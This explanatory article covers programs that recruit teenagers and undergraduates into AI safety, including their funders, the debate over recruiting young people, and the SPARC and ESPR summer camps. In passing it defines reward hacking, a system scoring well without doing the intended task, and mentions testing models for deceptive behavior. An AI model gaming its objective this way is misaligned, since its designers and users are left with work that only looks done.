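# Recruiting high school and undergraduate students into AI safety

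## What are these programs, and whom do they seek?

Since 2012, summer camps, scholarships, online courses and university clubs have introduced teenagers and undergraduates to the idea that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and that they might work to prevent one. The camps look for school students with unusual ability, especially in mathematics, and the clubs for undergraduates who might make AI safety their career. Much of the money for both has come from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

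### The field and the people who built it

AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence written with advice from the nominees of more than 30 countries, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labor market. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer steer or stop a capable system. Loss of control was the central worry of the field's founders. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned that worry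 into five technical problems. One is reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task its designers had in mind.

Philosophers still disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest answer, that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. A study of racial bias in hiring software would count by that test. They object that many researchers and organizations in the field talk as though it were specifically about future catastrophes. The recruitment programs mostly follow this narrower usage, as does the definition above. People who study the harms AI does today more often call their subject AI ethics, and they have often clashed with people in AI safety.

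Universities supplied few of the early workers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics thought of the people worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Recruits came through two overlapping networks. One was the rationality community, which grew from the website LessWrong, teaches methods for reasoning better and has long worried about AI. Its central writer, Yudkowsky, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long work of fan fiction that many prominent safety researchers credit with bringing them into the field.

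The other network was effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members began mainly with global poverty and paid for things like malaria nets. But EA asks people to compare problems before devoting a career or donations to one. It calls these problems cause areas, and they include AI risk, global poverty and animal welfare. The usual criteria are how much is at stake, how little others are already doing, and how far extra effort would help. AI risk did very well on the second of these. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that came out of EA, counts only a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. Anyone who accepted that the stakes were enormous could conclude that one additional capable person would make a real difference, especially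 a student, who could spend an entire career on the problem.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of this community by outside scholars, opens with an imagined computer science undergraduate who joins a student club, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and decides on a career reducing AI risk. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety papers in the evenings. Real careers have started in a similar way. Marius Hobbhahn was handed *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and in 2023 he started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

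Hobbhahn's story and the best available count of how people entered the field both come from a post by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving. In 2023 the foundation asked 329 people to name, without prompting, the four strongest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 11 percent named Yudkowsky's writing. Those are high shares for any one influence, but the foundation had chosen people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The survey therefore could not measure how many students attended the same reading groups and then did something else.

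### The funder

Coefficient Giving began as a way for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away their fortune. The couple set up a foundation called Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that instead of hiring their own staff, they worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create a separate project, which became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that the couple has given over $4 billion through it. Most of its causes are unrelated to AI, and it has funded malaria vaccine trials, campaigns against factory farming and efforts to get more housing built. It started funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and 80,000 Hours describes it as the largest funder of such work.

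The foundation's money for recruitment comes from its capacity-building team. Capacity building is the funder's term for bringing people into a field, which 80,000 Hours and others call "fieldbuilding". Bergal, a member of the team, reports that it has 11 staff, a third of the foundation's grantmakers on AI risk, and that it gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Only some of that money goes to young people. Most of the team's biggest grantees, as listed by Bergal, were training programs, events and workspaces used mainly by graduates and working adults. The list also included university groups, but no programs for school students.

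Open Philanthropy also funds many of those who write about this work, including 80,000 Hours and Transformer, a publication about AI that discloses the funding. It let the staff of one summer camp review its public write-up of their grant before publishing it. These ties don't make the organizations' figures wrong, and often no one else has collected any, but the organizations have an interest in reporting favorable numbers.

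### School students and undergraduates

The programs reach school students, who are mostly minors (under 18), and undergraduates, who are mostly legal adults. The two groups overlap in age. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) is for mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality — General Support*. The Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship program, took applications in its first year from anyone aged 14 to 19, and a few first-year undergraduates are still 17. The distinction still matters because a camp houses mostly minors, often a long way from home, while a university club meets adults on their own campus. An undergraduate who hears a one-sided case for a career in AI safety has lecturers, other clubs and a careers office within walking distance, which a 15-year-old at a ten-day camp does not.

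The two groups are also recruited differently. Camps select each student. Open Philanthropy's 2016 write-up, *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*, described the students at one camp as typically showing exceptional ability in mathematics, many of them with high scores in national or international contests. Three of the students in a recent class of about thirty had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world competition for school students. Picking teenagers this way is a form of talent search, which means looking systematically for unusually able young people, usually through tests, competitions or nominations. Talent search was an explicit part of the Atlas Fellowship, whose work Open Philanthropy described as applied research into finding talented students on a large scale.

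At universities, funders mostly choose student organizers, who then find the members. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports AI safety clubs, runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, which offers organizers money and mentors. In the fall of 2025 it had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. Kairos has since said it wants to start more groups at "top universities", so these programs are selective too, though university admissions offices do most of the selecting.

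### Four kinds of program

The most useful way to sort the programs is by what students receive, because that largely determines what the programs cost and how much of a student's time they take.

Residential camps offer a week or two of classes and company away from home. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), for example, takes about thirty students for ten days and is free. Some programs combine a camp with a scholarship, as the Atlas Fellowship did when it offered $50,000 and a summer program to about a hundred teenagers. School visits and online courses require much less commitment. Leaf, which is listed on the EA Forum's *Effective altruism outreach in schools* page as "programmes for exceptional teenagers", runs such courses. University groups are student clubs, often with outside funding, that run reading groups and events on AI safety or EA. Harvard's AI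 Safety Student Team is a well-known example.

Costs differ widely even between the two kinds of program that involve a camp. SPARC's staff put its budget at $100,000 to $150,000 a year, or at most $5,000 per student. The first Atlas scholarship was $50,000, ten times as much, not including food and lodging.

### A short timeline

- **2012.** SPARC begins. Its staff give this date in a 2026 appeal for money, Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, and say the camp has run every year since. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that the program had existed for three years, which would make it slightly younger.
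- **April 2022.** The Atlas Fellowship opens. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022) names two funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, the latter backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange went bankrupt that November.
- **November 2023.** Atlas announces that it is winding down, as EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page records, after two summers.
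- **August 2024.** Open Philanthropy gives SPARC $180,000 as an "exit grant", the term used in Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support*.
- **2025.** Open Philanthropy closes its own program for university groups and hands the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. It had already passed its EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- **2026.** Kairos (2026) announces $50 million from Coefficient Giving, to cover two years.

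The entries, in order, show the foundation's largest commitments shifting from school students to undergraduates and recent graduates. But the $180,000 and $50 million figures are not directly comparable, because only part of the $50 million will go to the clubs, and Kairos has not said how much. Kairos also runs a remote research program with more than 500 places per round, a series of short workshops and a residency, and it plans an incubator for new organizations.

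### What the programs say they are for

Some programs state AI safety as their aim. For example, Kairos limits the Pathfinder Fellowship to groups focused on AI safety or policy and sends EA groups elsewhere (*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). A student who joins such a group can tell its purpose from its name.

Other programs teach general reasoning and include AI as one of many subjects. In its second year, the Atlas Fellowship listed reasoning, markets, mathematical modeling and similar subjects as its core program. The risk from human-level AI was an elective, as were climate change, ending poverty and math puzzles. SPARC currently describes a similar mix, with AI safety classes alongside topology, statistics and a class on markets taught by a former trader.

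SPARC's backers have at times hoped it would draw students' attention to AI risk. In 2015 the camp won a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, for a summer program that would cover career choice, with AI safety research "as a primary consideration". The next year Open Philanthropy wrote that it was especially interested in the chance that SPARC might make students more aware of effective altruism and the risks of advanced AI. A former student gave a similar history in the LessWrong post *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!*, adding that the focus had since widened. The student's account of the founding is secondhand, but it is consistent with the 2015 grant.

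So what a camp teaches can differ from a donor's reason for funding it, even when both are sincere. This affects how to judge results. A student who becomes an algebraist counts as a failure for a club that exists to produce AI safety researchers, but may be a success for a camp that sets out to teach clear thinking. Counting that camp's alumni in AI safety jobs would measure whether the donor's hopes were met more than how well the camp taught. The difference also affects consent, because a parent who signs a form for a course in "applied rationality" may not know that a funder hopes the course will interest their child in AI risk.

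## Why recruit people years before they can do the work?

Someone worried about AI could spend a month on useful work, or spend it persuading an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of their career. Persuading the friend could nearly double what the first person achieves in a lifetime. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving uses this comparison, known as the multiplier argument, to urge more people into capacity building. The argument holds only if people that talented can be persuaded, as Bergal acknowledges, and only if the friend would not have joined anyway.

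The multiplier argument is a reason to recruit people, but not to recruit them young. A friend with a degree could start within months, while a 15-year-old is years from a first job. The fullest case for starting so early is Buck Shlegeris's *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020). Shlegeris, who now heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, credited many of the points to Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area, so the post is probably close to the funder's reasoning. It is about recruitment into EA generally, and it claims only that outreach to school students could be competitive with outreach to undergraduates and that none of the drawbacks looked decisive.

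### The premises and the replies

Waiting years for a recruit makes most sense if a few people produce much of a field's value. Shlegeris largely assumed this, advising recruiters to look for places with an unusual density of promising people and to work with them over weeks or months. Kairos likewise assumes "heavy-tailed returns to talent", meaning that the best people contribute many times what a typical person does. The closest thing to data comes from a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, which had advisers score each of the 217 respondents by the expected value of their career. Most scored below 100 and a few scored far higher. Open Philanthropy stressed that these scores were guesses, and people who had been in the field longer tended to score higher. The scores are therefore evidence that the funder believed in heavy tails, but they don't establish that it was right.

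Even if exceptional people exist, recruiters have to be able to spot them at 15. A later section covers evidence on this from mathematics competitions. Shlegeris thought that ability was harder to judge in high school than at university, and that able students were less concentrated there, since few high schools are as selective as a top college.

The next premise is that someone who hears about AI risk at 16 can still choose a degree with it in mind, whereas most students have already chosen by 20. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that EA has little to add at that age. The standard advice to a bright teenager is to get into a prestigious university, take a quantitative subject and do some internships, and Todd thought this advice was good and widely known. EA's more distinctive advice is about which problem to work on and where to donate. Todd said some of those options are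 over 100 times better than others by a person's own values, but people mostly make those choices later.

Another commenter offered more specific suggestions, including steering students toward economics and warning would-be doctors that one more doctor makes little difference. Todd thought only the warning about medicine wasn't already common advice, and pointed out that a mathematics or physics graduate can go on to a doctorate in economics, but an economics graduate can't easily move into mathematics or physics. Peter Hurford, another commenter, considered early planning one of the best reasons to reach people before university, but admitted not knowing what an earlier introduction would have changed in Hurford's own case. The remaining argument for starting early is one Todd conceded, that four more years to think about causes and learn about one of them could be quite useful.

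Shlegeris also argued that people seem to get harder to recruit as they age, at least from their thirties on, and that this trend might extend back into the teens, though perhaps not to ten-year-olds. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason when it invited proposals for programs for people aged 15 to 25, guessing that young people are more open to new ideas because they have fewer commitments. Shlegeris added that young people have lower standards for how knowledgeable or interesting a recruiter must be.

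If students are easier to persuade when they are young, recruiting them early may well bring in more people for the same effort. It is also a reason to trust their conviction less, because a student won over at 16 by a mediocre explanation of AI risk may fall for a mediocre explanation of something else at 18. Hurford argued that high schoolers of the "good student" type work hard to be liked by authority figures, so they may endorse EA views, even enthusiastically, without holding them very strongly. A camp that asks students on the last evening whether it has changed their plans would then get "yes" too often. Some commenters also had moral objections, one of them to Shlegeris's use of the word "convert".

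Shlegeris thought that fewer people compete for a school student's attention than for an undergraduate's, and that young people have more time to explore, especially between school and university. A commenter who had helped run Yale's EA group doubted this for the students recruiters most want, because they are often extremely busy and a program prestigious enough to attract them would compete with everything else on their college applications. The commenter acknowledged that these students have more free time in the summer, which fits the choice of summer camps as the main way to reach them.

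Hurford's most serious objection was that a student recruited at the end of school still has about four years of university before doing any of the work, and interest can fade in that time. Todd added that a recruiter can talk to an undergraduate about a particular job or about moving to a city where other people do this work. With a school student, the recruiter has to hope that a good university group exists and that the student joins it. So the value of a camp depends partly on the university groups its students find later. Open Philanthropy's partial answer was to hold programs just before students start university, so that they arrive ready to strengthen the local group. This helps with 18-year-olds, but a 15-year-old has three more years in which to lose interest.

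Shlegeris also worried that early recruitment could harm the people it was meant to find. Some people who discover EA stop thinking about mathematics for fun because they feel they should be learning about something important, like AI safety. Someone who does this very young may miss many interesting detours and end up a worse thinker. This would be an especially serious mistake for programs that select teenagers because they love hard problems. Shlegeris also feared that the rationality community could leave some young people isolated or disoriented, and mentioned the risk of abuse in a single line, which one commenter called far too little.

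### What the 2020 survey found about age

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose reports running Open Philanthropy's survey with Zabel, whose ideas Shlegeris's post largely presents, so the results are not quite an independent test of the argument. The foundation asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to name people whose careers looked valuable. It invited 242 of those people, offered each $200 and got 217 replies. Most respondents worked, or were thinking of working, on AI risk, biosecurity or the growth of EA and similar communities.

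These people first encountered ideas from EA, LessWrong, and work on catastrophic risks such as Bostrom's at an average age of about 21 and a median age of 20. Open Philanthropy found that 27 percent had encountered them at 18 or younger, which its call for proposals rounded to about 25 percent. It considered this share notable because few EA programs were aimed at people that age. Shlegeris had similar informal evidence from a small workshop for people new to the field, where about two-thirds raised their hands when asked whether they had heard of EA before turning 18.

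The survey also asked respondents the best age for them to have heard about the ideas, and the mean and median answers were both about 16. Rose converted written answers into numbers, counting "in high school" as 16 and "the earlier the better" as 12. These choices affected the mean, but leaving out the "earlier the better" group raised it only to 16.3. Many people explained that they would have chosen their studies differently. Only five, about 3 percent of those who answered, wished they had heard about the ideas later, by two to four years. Three of those five had first heard about them at 18 or younger, so the share was closer to 6 percent among people introduced early, though Open Philanthropy cautioned that the numbers were very small.

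The 2020 survey, like the one in 2023, covered only people who had stayed in or near the field. It missed anyone who was put off for good by a clumsy introduction at 15 but might have joined happily at 20. So although the 3 percent figure seems to strongly support starting early, it doesn't measure the share of teenagers who regret an early introduction.

The 27 percent figure has a similar limit. It is the share of successful recruits who started young, but a funder needs to know the share of young starters who become successful recruits. About 53 respondents started young, and the survey results don't show how many teenagers had encountered the ideas in total. If 500 had, roughly one in ten went on to promising work. If 50,000 had, it was about one in a thousand.

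Rose acknowledged two more problems with the "best age" answers. Respondents might want to seem like people who would always have been sympathetic, or might misremember their younger selves as closer to their present views. After allowing for both, Rose was still more optimistic about work with high schoolers than before. A small update in that direction seems reasonable. The answers are decent evidence that people who are already committed would have liked a head start, especially in choosing what to study.

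The EA Survey, a much broader poll of the movement, points to a somewhat later age. In its 2019 data, engagement with EA was highest among people who first got involved at about 20. Those who started at 18 or 21 were close behind, followed by those who started at 17, 22 or 23. People who started at 15 or 16 were less engaged still, though there were so few of them that the estimates were very uncertain. The survey also missed people who had left EA, and it measured how involved people said they were, not what they had achieved. EA in those years was also built largely around university groups, which may have suited 20-year-olds best.

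### What a four-year wait costs

Shlegeris estimated how much the delay reduces the value of a recruit's work. Suppose that work done a year from now is worth 10 percent less than the same work done today, perhaps because the field is small and early contributions shape what comes later. A first-year high school student is about four years younger than a first-year undergraduate. If both will do the same work at the same age, the younger recruit's work is worth 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, as much as the older one's. Shlegeris thought this was tolerable because recruiting school students might plausibly be 35 percent cheaper, which would roughly cancel the loss.

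That 35 percent saving was a guess, and the cost per successful recruit depends far more on how many participants take up the work because of the program. Commenters' estimates of this differed widely. One knew of nobody in Britain or the EU who had come through SPARC, its European offshoot or a school outreach project and was working full time on EA causes, and suggested a rate below 1 percent. Another had looked at similar programs and was excited about the careers of one participant in three, but admitted to having had an incentive to be optimistic and to not knowing how much the programs had caused. At $5,000 a student, the top of SPARC's range, each successful recruit would cost $15,000 if one student in three succeeded and $500,000 if one in a hundred did.

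The calculation also assumes that the work will go on mattering indefinitely. Many people in AI safety expect a time after which new work makes little difference, because a catastrophe has happened, or the main problems have been solved, or AI systems do the work better than people can. Adding such a date changes the answer a great deal. Say an undergraduate recruit starts work in year 2 and a school recruit in year 6, and the work stops mattering when year *T* begins. Each recruit's value is then the sum of 0.9ᵗ over the years *t* that they work:

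value = 0.9ˢ + 0.9ˢ⁺¹ + … + 0.9ᵀ⁻¹, where *s* is the starting year.

With a ten-year horizon (*T* = 10), the undergraduate works from year 2 through year 9, for a total of 4.61. The school student works from year 6 through year 9, for a total of 1.83, or 40 percent as much. With a seven-year horizon, the totals are 3.32 and 0.53, so the school student's total is only 16 percent of the undergraduate's. The table also includes a recruit who is one year younger than the undergraduate and starts in year 3.

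| When the work stops mattering | Value of a recruit four years younger | Value of a recruit one year younger |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% | 90% |
| Year 20 | 60% | 88% |
| Year 10 | 40% | 82% |
| Year 7 | 16% | 76% |

Most of the drop comes from the deadline. Even without discounting, the recruit who is four years younger would be worth only 50 percent as much with a ten-year horizon and 20 percent as much with a seven-year one, because they would have fewer years to work. At the discounted figures, recruiting a school student would have to be 60 percent cheaper to break even with a ten-year horizon and 84 percent cheaper with a seven-year one. The drop is much smaller in the right-hand column. A student about to leave school loses little by being young, so the case against waiting applies mainly to 14- and 15-year-olds.

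The model is crude. It doesn't account for fading interest, which would make early recruitment look worse. If half of the school recruits lose interest before year 6, their value halves again, to 20 percent with a ten-year horizon. Other omissions would make it look better. The model counts every year of work the same, so it gives no credit for choosing a better degree or spending four more years thinking about the problem. It also treats all recruits as equally able, while the argument for talent search is that a few will be worth far more than the rest. If a camp finds one such person whom no university group would have found, a discount of 60 percent may not matter much.

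The calculation also compares two different people, a school student and an undergraduate. Many of the students who attend a selective camp will go on to universities that have AI safety groups. If a student would have joined one of those groups anyway, the camp gives them some extra preparation but doesn't add a career to the field, and it may not make their career start any earlier. The multiplier argument counts a whole career as the gain, so it would greatly overstate what the camp achieved for that student.

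### Shorter timelines

In AI safety, "timelines" are estimates of how soon AI will match or surpass people at most important work. A four-year delay could look like a modest inconvenience when Shlegeris wrote in 2020, but by 2026 it was a more serious objection. One commenter on Bergal's post wrote that short timelines weaken the case for work with high school students. The commenter thought they did little to weaken the case for other capacity building, because many people, including some undergraduates, had begun useful work within a year of getting involved.

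Kairos also worried that undergraduates would take too long to start contributing. It used to think that its most promising people needed one to three years, and it considered redirecting much of its effort as a result. It now estimates 5 to 9 months and is expanding its support for university groups. It credits the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led people to quit well-paid jobs or drop out of university.

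The estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top tenth of its research program and the top 30 percent of its program for club organizers. Kairos does not say how it picks them, and if people look promising partly because they move quickly, the estimate will make the program look better than it is. Kairos also published it while announcing a large grant and recruiting staff. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, it widens the gap between undergraduates and school students, because a 20-year-old can leave university for a job in AI safety, though that may be unwise, while a 15-year-old mostly has to finish school. Moving the undergraduate's start in the model from year 2 to year 1, with the school student's still at year 6, lowers the younger recruit's relative value from 40 to 33 percent with a ten-year horizon, and from 16 to 13 percent with a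 seven-year one.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some outside evidence on how fast AI is advancing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with access to internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted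 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A faster pace of research doesn't establish what value of *T* to use, because it doesn't give a date after which safety work stops mattering. Some readers have inferred dates from it anyway. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors, possibly less than a year away. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong, that progress could hit bottlenecks, or that the companies could stop or be made to stop. A 15-year-old who attends a camp in the summer of 2027 and then follows the usual path will graduate from university in about 2034. If anything like the naive extrapolation is right, almost none of the work that student might do as a graduate will come in time.

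Automation also casts doubt on the premise about degrees. Another commenter under Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who seriously take up AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. Others replied that most of the field's influence comes from explaining the situation to people and helping governments and companies respond, and that this work will need people for longer. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with searching for teenagers who are exceptional at mathematics, and it makes choosing a degree at 17 for its use in AI research riskier.

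Some people in EA defend recruiting the young by pointing to futures in which AI progress slows down, perhaps because governments or companies slow it. Today's students would then have time to matter, and a generation that understood the risks would be very useful. The arithmetic gives this some support. Suppose the work is equally likely to stop mattering in year 7 or to matter indefinitely. The expected work of a recruit four years younger is then 51 percent of the undergraduate's, provided that a year of work is worth as much in one future as in the other. This is higher than 41 percent, the average of the 16 and 66 percent for the two futures, because the longer future contains many more years of work for both recruits. So someone who thinks short timelines are likely but far from certain still has reason to fund a cheap and effective camp. But even if the work never stops mattering,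 the younger recruit is worth only 66 percent as much as the undergraduate, unless early recruitment finds better people, prepares them better or costs much less.

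## How do the summer camps SPARC and ESPR work?

SPARC, in California, and ESPR, in England, are free summer camps that each take about 30 teenagers who are strong in math for ten or eleven days. Both teach AI as one subject among many.

### Origins

*AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) names five founders of SPARC, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. Both were graduate students who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they became well-known AI safety researchers. The founders ran the camp with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit whose workshops teach adults to notice biases in their thinking and make better decisions. They based the first courses on things they wished they had known in high school, and borrowed others from CFAR.

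Critch, another founder, described the aims of the early camps in *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*. He wrote that students would learn mathematics for "world-scale decisions", such as judging how efficient a charity is. They would also practice spotting biases in choices like picking a career, and improve their work habits and social skills so that they could join teams working on important problems. The plan included basic machine learning but didn't mention AI risk.

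ESPR began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot for about 20 students. Open Philanthropy set aside $120,000 for the pilot and wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* that the pilot probably wouldn't happen that year without the money. The camp took its present name in 2017. Timelines Wiki dates its separation from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to May 2019, when CFAR announced that Jan Kulveit would run it as an independent organization. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, operations moved to Czechia, but the camp still meets in England.

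The Czech organization is now called FABRIC and runs several camps, including the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR) for people aged 16 to 21. FABRIC also held ASPR in Taiwan in February 2024 and February 2025, and WARP in Oxford in March 2024, jointly with SPARC. In 2025, PAIR ran from July 28 to August 7 and ESPR from August 21 to 31, both in Somerset. In 2026, ESPR ran from July 26 to August 5 and PAIR from August 22 to September 1. FABRIC lists no other camps for 2026.

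SPARC has since left CFAR too. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant for the camp went to CFAR, but its 2024 grant went to SPARC itself, which is now a registered nonprofit.

### Getting in

Students apply in the winter. For 2026, SPARC set a deadline of January 24 and promised answers by mid-April. Borderless' *SPARC*, an entry in a directory of student programs, lists the camp's admission rules. Applicants can live anywhere in the world, and most of those accepted are in at least 11th grade, the second-to-last year of American high school. They submit a written application and sometimes have a short interview, but they don't need grades, test scores or references. ESPR takes students aged 16 to 19, with the minimum age set by the venue's rules. It uses the same application form as PAIR, though nobody can attend both in one summer.

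The first SPARC camps were for students with top national rankings in mathematics competitions. Today SPARC looks for people who are curious, reflective or good at simplifying hard problems. Yan Zhang, the camp's director, told Kumar that SPARC had also done well with writers and original thinkers, who "bring something that the Math Olympiad kids don't have". Competition results probably still help, since SPARC invites applicants to describe awards they are proud of.

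Some applicants hear about the camps from former students. Homerton College's *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* recommends the camp to school students because several current Cambridge undergraduates enjoyed it. FABRIC also advertises on LessWrong, where *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* asked readers to apply or share the link with someone the right age. Teenagers who read LessWrong have very likely already seen arguments about AI risk.

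This makes it harder to tell what the camp adds. A counselor who interviewed applicants for ESPR in 2017, and had attended the camp a year earlier, estimated that about one student in six gained a lot from it in effective altruism or rationality. Most of those students had known about the ideas before they arrived. The counselor had also made bets about which applicants would thrive, and some of the bets failed. Interviews seemed good at screening out poor fits, but the counselor could not see how the rejected applicants would have done, and suspected that much of the selection came from where ESPR advertised.

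### A day at camp

A normal day at SPARC starts with breakfast and a short meeting. Students then have three seminars, at nine, ten and eleven, usually in groups of six to eight. Electives and activities fill the afternoon, and a guest speaks at seven in the evening. SPARC's *Student life* also mentions two rest days, so an eleven-day camp has room for at most 27 hours of seminars. Christiano (2017), in *SPARC*, gave a similar figure of 30 hours over 12 days for an earlier version of the camp.

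Many classes teach students to reason with numbers about things outside mathematics. In "statistical street fighting", they use basic arithmetic to catch misleading claims. A forecasting class teaches calibration, which means that about 90 percent of the things you say you are 90 percent sure of should turn out to be true. Students also compete at making rough estimates in a "Fermithon".

The sample day ESPR describes opens with a class on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief when new evidence comes in, and applies it to medical tests. If 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test catches 90 percent of cases but wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 9 percent chance of being ill. The next class is about why talented people so rarely set ambitious goals and carry them out. The last class before lunch is about noticing manipulation,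 such as a car salesman's claim that an offer expires tonight. In the afternoon, students take a walk and look for things they can't explain, and later some of them teach sessions on subjects like the board game Go or swing dancing. The day ends with stargazing and "Midnight Mathematics".

Classes at ESPR are optional. SPARC made half of its classes optional in 2017, and Zhang reported that the optional classes stayed full. Both camps give students a lot of freedom to start projects. SPARC students have built a zip line to carry food between buildings and folded what their instructors call the largest origami dragon in the world. ESPR's 2017 students went into London to persuade companies to do them favors, and one group brought back a guest speaker.

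Former students often write warmly about the camps. Chen attended SPARC in 2013 and 2014, returned as a counselor in 2015, and in *Things SPARC* credited the camp with perhaps a quarter of the life skills Chen used regularly. Classes covered posture, working out why you avoid things like exercise, and getting used to discomfort, one year by climbing trees. Chen also became more willing to take unusual paths, such as more or less dropping out of high school to train for the IMO. In 2018, Chen added a warning that the description was now much less accurate because Chen's values and the camp's direction had both changed substantially.

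The other students' accounts are mostly about the people they met. In *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!*, a student who already knew many of the ideas from LessWrong found it pivotal to meet people the same age who took them seriously. swan-07 (2024), in *Aspr*, described the Taiwanese camp, on a sheep farm in the mountains, as an experience "that changed who I am as a person". Much of the post is about hiking, shearing sheep, karaoke and a surprise outing that lasted until three in the morning. ESPR also tells applicants that alumni consistently value the atmosphere and the other participants more than the classes.

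These accounts may lean positive, because people who disliked a camp have less reason to write about it, and Chen and the LessWrong writer were both encouraging readers to apply. The most critical account comes from the 2017 ESPR counselor. In the camp's own survey, 72 percent of students gave 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked how glad they were to have come. But the counselor wasn't sure they had learned much they could use afterward, and heard many of them say they had no idea how to explain the camp to their families. Volunteers had quit, staff had quarreled, and nobody had clearly decided who was responsible for what. Students can have a wonderful time at a badly organized camp, and the survey question doesn't measure whether they think any better a year later.

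### What students hear about AI

SPARC's coverage of AI grew in its first few years. According to Christiano's slides from January 2017, the camp had just added an explicit discussion of AI's impacts and ethics. Kumar counted more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risks across the summers of 2016 and 2017. Some were technical, including an introduction to the programming library TensorFlow, while others, like Christiano's "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding", dealt with the future and how to improve it. If each class lasted an hour, a student who attended them all would have spent roughly a sixth of the teaching time in them.

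The instructors were unusually distinguished for a high school camp. Christiano, Steinhardt and John Schulman, who taught a class on optimization, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three others. A 16-year-old could learn about AI safety from people who were helping to create the field, and could talk to them over dinner. These instructors had also committed their careers to the field, and their example was a kind of persuasion even if nobody explicitly urged students to join.

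Zhang told Kumar, "We have a lot of conversations about EA, but we don't push the students." Christiano gave a compatible rationale for the camp, arguing that SPARC could identify students with a good chance of becoming top researchers and that technology would turn out better if such people were more thoughtful.

ESPR's 2017 staff openly disagreed about the camp's purpose. The counselor who criticized the camp wanted it to produce people who would work on effective altruism and rationality. Others wanted students to play with many ideas without being pushed toward particular ones, and they largely got their way. Two guests spoke about effective altruism and existential risk, but the program also had classes on cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing. The mission statement was vague enough for all the staff to accept, so they ended up having the argument during the camp. Kumar described ESPR as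 "explicitly focused on AI risk", which is an overstatement if the 2017 program was typical.

AI safety is now a regular part of SPARC. Staff wrote in their 2026 Manifund appeal that the instructors have worked at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and BlueDot, which runs courses for people who want to enter the field. The staff call this part of the curriculum "AI literacy (more safety oriented)" but don't give the number of hours. Recent guest speakers have come from the AI company Anthropic, the payments company Stripe and the investment firm Citadel. At FABRIC, students who mainly want to study AI can choose PAIR, which covers how current systems work and compares them with mathematical theories of the human mind.

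### After the camp

Students can stay in touch with the camps for years. Some return as counselors, as Chen did. Others attend a sister camp, like swan-07, who went to SPARC in 2022 and ASPR in 2024. SPARC has helped alumni run mathematics competitions at their colleges and organize retreats for programmers and writers, and it has helped international and lower-income alumni apply to American universities. FABRIC supports an alumni community of almost 400 people, most of them still at university or younger.

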